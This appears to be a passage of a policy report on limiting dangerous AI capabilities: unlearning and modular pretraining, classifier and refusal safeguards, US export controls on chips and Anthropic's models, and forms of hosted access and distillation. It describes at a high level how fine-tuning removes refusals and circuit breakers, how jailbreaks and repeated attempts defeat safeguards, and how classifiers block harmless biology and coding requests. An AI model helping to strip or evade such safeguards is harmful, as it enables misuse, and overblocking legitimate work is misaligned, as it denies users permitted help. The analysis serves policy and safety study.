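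One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But it quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A health ministry that adapted such a model to a local language might remove the safeguard by accident. Combining circuit breaking with filtering helped against several attacks, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

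Unlearning is difficult because training spreads knowledge through the whole network. Shilov and colleagues tried to prevent this spread while training a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small group of weights in each layer for biology, and only those weights changed when the model trained on an article labelled as biology. For some other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology.

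They compared this with filtering and RMU, a leading unlearning method, by measuring how much biology text each model needed to become as good at biology as a model that had never lost that ability.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
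| Deleting reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The models with deleted weights therefore had to be retrained on about two-thirds as much biology as the training data had contained, which suggests that the deletion had removed most of the knowledge. But a subject that makes up so little of the training data takes little training to restore, for anyone who has the text.

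Reserved weights tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In another experiment, the team tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens, because most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish also ended up in the reserved weights. In the Wikipedia experiment, using reserved weights took 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

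Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model had a core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The output of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, a virology paper always changes the virology module and changes the core only half the time. An operator can later switch each module on or off, so one model can run in 16 versions. A supplier could offer virology to a hospital and nuclear physics to a power company.

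At 800 million weights, this modular model nearly matched separately filtered models, which needed five training runs instead of one. It did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. In that test, an ordinary model reached the modular model's accuracy on the removed subject 60% of the way through its training and the filtered model's accuracy 85% of the way through, which means the filtered model kept more of its ability in that subject.

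Even 60% is far from zero, probably because predicting a virology paper takes a lot of general scientific English as well as virology. Removal became more complete as the team enlarged the model to 5 billion weights, but leading models are far larger. The fine-tuning test was also light, using about 0.5 million tokens per subject compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

The cybersecurity result needs the most caution because Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

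### One model under two sets of locks

Developers of the most capable models therefore rely mainly on locks: refusal training, account checks, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs. Determined users can get past all of these with methods known as jailbreaks, which have a long record of success.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity locks removed, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic suspended access to both for a time. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic also planned a version for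 selected biologists, with biology and chemistry unlocked and cybersecurity still locked. It repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The locks did well in the tests Anthropic reported. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, although that test included no attempts to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public contest with rewards produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

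OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely released version reviews and patches code but refuses advanced requests, such as building an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

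On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers may stop some that get past the model's own refusals. Still, repeated attempts raise the chance of success, which is why providers watch accounts as well as individual requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

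### What the locks cost legitimate users

Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admits that some of the requests they catch are harmless. A law firm may never notice the classifiers, but a biologist will run into them constantly, because Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 made parts of the company's own drug-design work about ten times faster. Laboratories outside Anthropic's access programme cannot use Mythos 5 for such work, though they get answers from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal.

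OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Neither company's launch announcement gives the share of blocked requests that were harmless, which outsiders would need to judge how much the checks disrupt legitimate work.

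Some locks protect the supplier's business as well as the public. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 also restricts help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic at first planned to alter a narrow set of these requests without telling the user. It reversed this within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and users now see when the older model takes over. A country that depends on hosted access could not easily have detected the hidden changes.

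### Why locks fail when the weights leave

Classifiers and account checks work only on the provider's servers, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it remains after download, but Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which cheap fine-tuning removed it.

Access to Mythos 5's abilities through Fable 5 is therefore safe only while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself. Anyone who obtained Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, since the two are the same model. A developer that wanted to hand over weights would have to remove the dangerous abilities first. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before release, which would leave the recipient nothing to unlock. The recipient could still retrain the model on virology, and much of the necessary text is in published research papers.

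## Export controls on chips, model weights and access

Anthropic can enforce the safeguards on its models because it keeps the weights, but governments can also restrict who uses the models. In June 2026 the United States used export law to bar every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models. It already restricted exports of AI chips, and in 2025 it had come close to restricting exports of model weights.

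These controls resemble the nuclear trigger lists, which name items that can be exported only under conditions such as inspection. Whoever writes such a list must decide which items to include, how to measure them, and what to require for their export. The table lists the main attempts to do this, along with European and Californian laws that use similar measures for models but do not restrict exports.

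| Item | Measure | What it sets off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Processing performance | US export licence for many countries and all Chinese companies | In force since 2022, often revised |
| Weights of closed models | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | US export licence | Published January 2025, never enforced |
| Use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The two models, by name | US licence for any foreign user | In force 12 to 30 June 2026 |
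| General-purpose models sold in the EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Testing, security and reporting duties | In force |
| Frontier models in California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force |

### How the United States lists chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. It revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first rule was based on how fast a chip computed and exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS then replaced connection speed with performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area.

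The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Chips do 8-bit operations roughly twice as fast, so the score is about the same at either bit length. A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

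Before the latest changes, exporters needed a licence to send listed chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated. BIS normally refused licences for China.

US policy towards China has since tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and in July it said it would allow them. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with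 a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, although its TPP is more than three times the level that puts a chip on the list.

An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. China and Macau together may receive no more than half as many units of a chip as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

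Most of these conditions protect American supply and the American lead, though the customer checks might keep out a known military buyer. Oddly, the rule also meant that a Chinese company could have its application for H200s in Shanghai considered on its merits, but still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted them for a data centre in Malaysia.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows how little the supplier knows about where its chips are.

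The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect, but have not proved, that it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. American agents and Singapore police have checked Megaspeed's sites together, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on to undeclared destinations.

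Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally. A company in Beijing that sends its training jobs to a data centre in Malaysia imports nothing, so controls on shipments do not apply. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and it is unclear whether the companies would have smuggled the chips or rented them.

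BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send listed chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among connected sites. If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

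The rule places its condition on the chip, which crosses a border, so it does not have to treat the rental itself as an export. The condition still applies after delivery, so a data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it starts renting that much of the hardware to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres already renting out that much have 90 days to get a licence.

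The limit is a serious obstacle to a Chinese company building a frontier model, but it barely restricts altering a finished one. At 16 bits, 750 chips with a total of 12 million TPP can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁷ if a training run keeps them busy 40% of the time. At that rate, training the 70-billion-weight model described at the start of this report, which needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take nearly eight months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The fine-tuning that restored dangerous biology knowledge to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same chips could do in less than a minute.

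BIS tried to separate one harmless use from the rest by exempting computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products for online shoppers. The operator has to file a report to claim the exemption, because the same chips could run almost anything.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

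### The plan to license model weights

A file of weights is far easier to move than a data centre full of chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added weights to its list through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Framework would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with a trillion weights reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Framework included an exception for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries.

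The Framework also set worldwide licensing rules for chips. It limited how much computing power many countries could buy and gave easier terms to data centres that met security standards. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while continuing to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries". This was the closest the United States has come to a nuclear-style bargain for AI, in which customers accept conditions in return for supplies, but the US government wrote the terms without negotiating them with customers.

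Open weights needed no licence, however much compute was used to train them. American export rules generally leave out software that a developer has made freely available, since controlling a file that anyone can download would achieve little. The exemption meant, oddly, that a developer would have needed a licence to send a model privately to a hospital group in Kenya, but not to post the same file publicly online.

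Industry mostly objected to the chip rules. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote that the Framework covered technology already found in gaming computers and would do nothing for American security, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. A trade association warned that the Framework would fragment supply chains and discourage customers from using American technology. Both spoke for companies that wanted to sell more chips, but any control that one country imposes alone carries the risks the association described.

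The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the Framework. Legally, the administration only stopped enforcing the Framework. BIS formally removed the regulations, including the list entry for model weights, in the November 2026 rule.

### Compute thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act also uses a training-compute threshold, but to decide which developers have extra safety duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

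California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. Neither law stops a developer from sending a model abroad.

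A FLOP count works better as a trigger for such duties than as a reason to ban an export. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But a FLOP count is a weak guide to how dangerous a particular model is.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Training a student model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of these answers takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the Californian threshold. The teacher may have needed far more compute, but someone else supplied it. The student will usually be weaker overall, though it could come close to its teacher in the narrow area its owner cares about.

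Training compute also leaves out what a user spends on running the model. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 2% of attempts, and the user can test each one automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The amount of computation used to train a model stays the same however many times a user runs it on a task. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview took a thousand runs, and a user with a larger budget could have paid for more.

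Specialised biological models fall well under the thresholds. Evo 2, one of the models behind the designed bacteriophages, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of genetic sequence, which comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one, and both laws concern only general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed this gap with a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower threshold for biology was a sensible fix, but it would still apply equally to a model trained on crop genes and one trained on human viruses.

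### The directive of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department bypassed measures of this kind and imposed controls on two specific models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials say Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

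On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports from a copy seen by Reuters.

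He used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without public consultation. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds he gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but knows of no precedent for applying this regulation to every foreigner in the world.

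Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that they might be using the suspended models indirectly, through sales software or coding tools that passed requests to Anthropic. An American business could therefore lose a service because of an order about foreigners, even if it had never used the models directly.

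Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

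Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

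Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor. The government had reason to take even a small bypass seriously, because a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would give a user the abilities of Mythos 5. But if Anthropic's tests are accurate, the order did not withhold anything the reported technique had exposed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the order.

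### Is answering a question an export?

US export rules cover both goods that leave the country and technology released to foreign nationals. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three opinions from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of software is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

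*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, disputes a reply the government might have made, that users can distil a model from its answers and so access could eventually give them much of the technology. The essay notes that a programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet under existing rules giving that program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. That theory addresses the danger more directly, but the directive covered the models as a whole, including their help with poetry and tax forms.

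NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers in Canada lost access, sued the US government on 23 June. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company dropped the case in early July, after the government had withdrawn the order. The legal question therefore remains open, and a later administration could try the same approach.

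### How access came back

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. The annex named more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, which draws on AFP and Reuters. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

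For four days, selected Americans could use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the safer one. This arrangement makes sense if the government was worried about who the users were, but it did little to help hospitals and banks abroad, which run much of the same software. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that models like Mythos can help cyber defenders all over the world.

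On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing on X that a licence was "no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing AFP, Reuters and dpa). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic sought permission to add foreign partners. European politicians had already begun to call the American power to impose such controls a "kill switch".

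OpenAI went through a similar but quieter process. On 26 June, at the government's request but without an export order, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

### Comparison with the nuclear lists

Nuclear suppliers control exports of objects such as centrifuge rotors and reactor vessels, which customs officers can recognise and stop. Chips are also physical goods, but they are much smaller and have many more uses. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods must pass a physical chokepoint and officials can track them by serial number. Model weights can be sent over the internet, and when people abroad use a hosted model, only their questions and its answers cross the border. A government can still order a provider to shut off a hosted model, as it did in June, but it then relies on the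 provider to identify which users are foreign.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply shared guidelines, so a customer refused by one member cannot simply turn to another. A supplier that acted alone would mostly lose the sale, because the customer could buy elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for AI is in chipmaking equipment, where the Netherlands and Japan have controls similar to the American ones. The United States wrote the chip thresholds and the Diffusion Framework on its own, and the June directive covered a single company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout, and in Anthropic's tests both could do what the directive was meant to prevent.

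An IAEA inspector can visit an exported reactor under an agreement that its owner has signed. BIS has no such inspectorate for chips and relies on customer records, reports from exporters and occasional visits that need the host government's cooperation. The Megaspeed case suggests that this process is slow. Some senators want chips that report their location, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Nobody can inspect a copied file of weights unless they know who has it. With hosted access, however, the provider can see every request, which gives it a fuller view than the IAEA has of any reactor. But the provider reports to its own government, and if that government decides to cut off a foreign customer, the customer has no neutral inspector to appeal to.

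## Sharing the use of models: applications, hosted access and open weights

A provider can let people abroad use a model without handing it over. How much control the provider keeps depends on the form of access. The table lists the forms in order, from the easiest to control to the one that nobody can control.

| Form of access | What the recipient gets | What the provider can see, limit or withdraw | What escapes |
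|---|---|---|---|
| Application for one task | Answers to one kind of question | All use, if the program runs online; can end the service | Very little |
| General chat service | A general model, one conversation at a time | Every conversation; can set limits and close accounts | Individual answers |
| API | The same model inside the recipient's own software | Every request, but not always the person behind it; can cap or cut off use | Answers in bulk |
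| Fine-tuning through an API | A private variant on the provider's servers | The training examples and the requests; can delete the variant | Answers, possibly with weaker refusals |
| Weights held by a licensed national operator | A model running inside the country | Whatever the contract and hardware allow; can end the licence | The file, if the operator copies it |
| Open weights | The model itself | Nothing | Everything |

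The order is approximate. The developer of a program that reads chest X-rays on an offline laptop cannot see how it is used, and so in one sense has less control over it than over a chat service. However, someone who steals a copy can use it only to read chest X-rays.

### Applications for one task

MacPherson and colleagues tested such a program in a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, and published the results in 2021. They randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray that software scored for signs of tuberculosis. Within 56 days, 15 of the 497 people in the X-ray group (3.0%) had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of the 473 in usual care (1.1%). The median wait for treatment was one day in the X-ray group and 11 days in usual care. Few people started treatment in either group, and the trial tested the X-ray and the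 software together, so it doesn't show how much the software added. But an X-ray is of limited use in a clinic that has no radiologist and no other way to get it read that day.

Many newer applications are a layer of software around a general model. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The study found no significant difference in patients' own reports of their recovery. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and fewer errors in the records matter only if patients eventually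 do better.

A clinician who uses AI Consult gets only medical advice. Penda, which built the tool, has access to the general model behind it. A supplier that wants to share only the medical application must therefore build that application itself or trust the company that does.

Dennis and colleagues count applications for health, education and farming among the few forms of sharing that donors could fund immediately. They suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product before anyone has developed it. Both suit cases like tuberculosis screening, where the need is clear but the customers have little money.

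### General chat services

A chat service is more flexible than a single-task program, and its benefits depend more on the user. In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone offered randomly chosen secondary-school pupils six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Pupils who received the offer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. That is a large gain for six weeks, but the other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.

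Small business owners in Kenya had more mixed results. Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Free access to a chatbot may therefore widen gaps within a country while narrowing the gap between countries.

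### What a month of access costs

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that what they called moderate monthly use of an API, a million input tokens and a million output tokens, cost $18 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table updates their figures with later models at their release prices and with 2024 GDP per head, which was about $2,700 in India and $1,130 in Ethiopia.

| Purchase | Cost per month | Share of monthly GDP per head, India | Share, Ethiopia |
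|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (January 2025 figures) | $18 | 9% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | $18 | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | $6 | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | $0.70 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT Plus subscription | $20 | 9% | 21% |

The price of a strong American model barely changed, although the model improved a great deal. It became less affordable in Ethiopia because the country's currency lost much of its value in 2024. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

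A million tokens each way is also a lot of conversation. A farmer who asks 20 questions a month, each with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, uses 10,000 tokens each way. That costs 18 cents with Sonnet 4.6, or about 0.2% of average monthly income in Ethiopia, and less than a cent with DeepSeek. The real share would be somewhat higher, because Amharic text often takes more tokens than the same text in English and most farmers earn less than the average. Even so, token costs do not keep simple advice from poor farmers. They matter much more for software development or long research tasks, which can use millions of tokens in a day.

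Subscriptions are a worse deal for light users because everyone pays the same amount. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer had introduced sliding-scale prices, and that customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the cheaper rate. OpenAI tried such pricing in August 2025 with a limited plan in India for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month.

### Fine-tuned variants and national hosts

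Some recipients need to change the model itself. With fine-tuning through an API, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private variant on them and keeps it on its own servers. The provider can inspect the examples, test the variant and delete it. But Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise its refusals.

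A provider can also place the weights with a licensed operator in the recipient's country. Patient records can then stay in the country, and a hospital does not depend on an undersea cable to use the model. Google already sells its Gemini models on machines that customers keep in their own data centres, some of them with no internet connection. The provider may see none of the requests sent to a model hosted this way, and it has to rely on the operator to screen users, keep the model's safeguards switched on and guard the weights.

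Hardware could make up for some of this lost control. Gomes describes chips that check a licence locally and slow down when it expires, and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that can run a model without revealing its weights. The customer could use the model without getting the file, much as suppliers of "black box" enrichment plants try to share the output without the design. Secure enclaves are not ready for the largest models. Most are on ordinary processors, and in tests Gomes cites, graphics chips ran the same models about 12 times as fast on average. An expiring licence also lets the foreign supplier cut off the customer's use, which the customer may have hoped to avoid.

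### Training one model on another's answers

In all but the last two rows of the first table, the weights stay with the provider, but users still receive the model's answers. Distillation, which means training another model on those answers, is the main way capability can spread through hosted access.

In the original technique, a weaker "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to possible next tokens. Training reduces the loss

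L = −Σ q(v) · log p(v),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This requires the full list of probabilities at each step. An API customer generally sees only the tokens the teacher chose, so the loss for each one shrinks to

L = −log p(chosen token).

This is the same loss that developers use to train a model on ordinary text. Distillation through an API is therefore ordinary training on text written by a better model. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* notes that they also let outsiders do this for products that do not compete with theirs. A health ministry might use a strong model's answers to train a small Hausa model that runs on a clinic's phone.

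The most valuable answers include the reasoning that the teacher model writes before it replies. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, compared with only 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, a harder set, it reached between 12% and 16% with worked solutions, hardly better than the 11% with final answers alone.

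The first result is less dramatic than it looks, because Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model scores above 70% on GSM8K. The student could probably already do most of the arithmetic and learned how to set it out. The second result suggests that a small student cannot learn everything in its teacher's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" because a student can match its teacher on one test and still lack abilities that the test does not measure.

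### What developers reported in 2026

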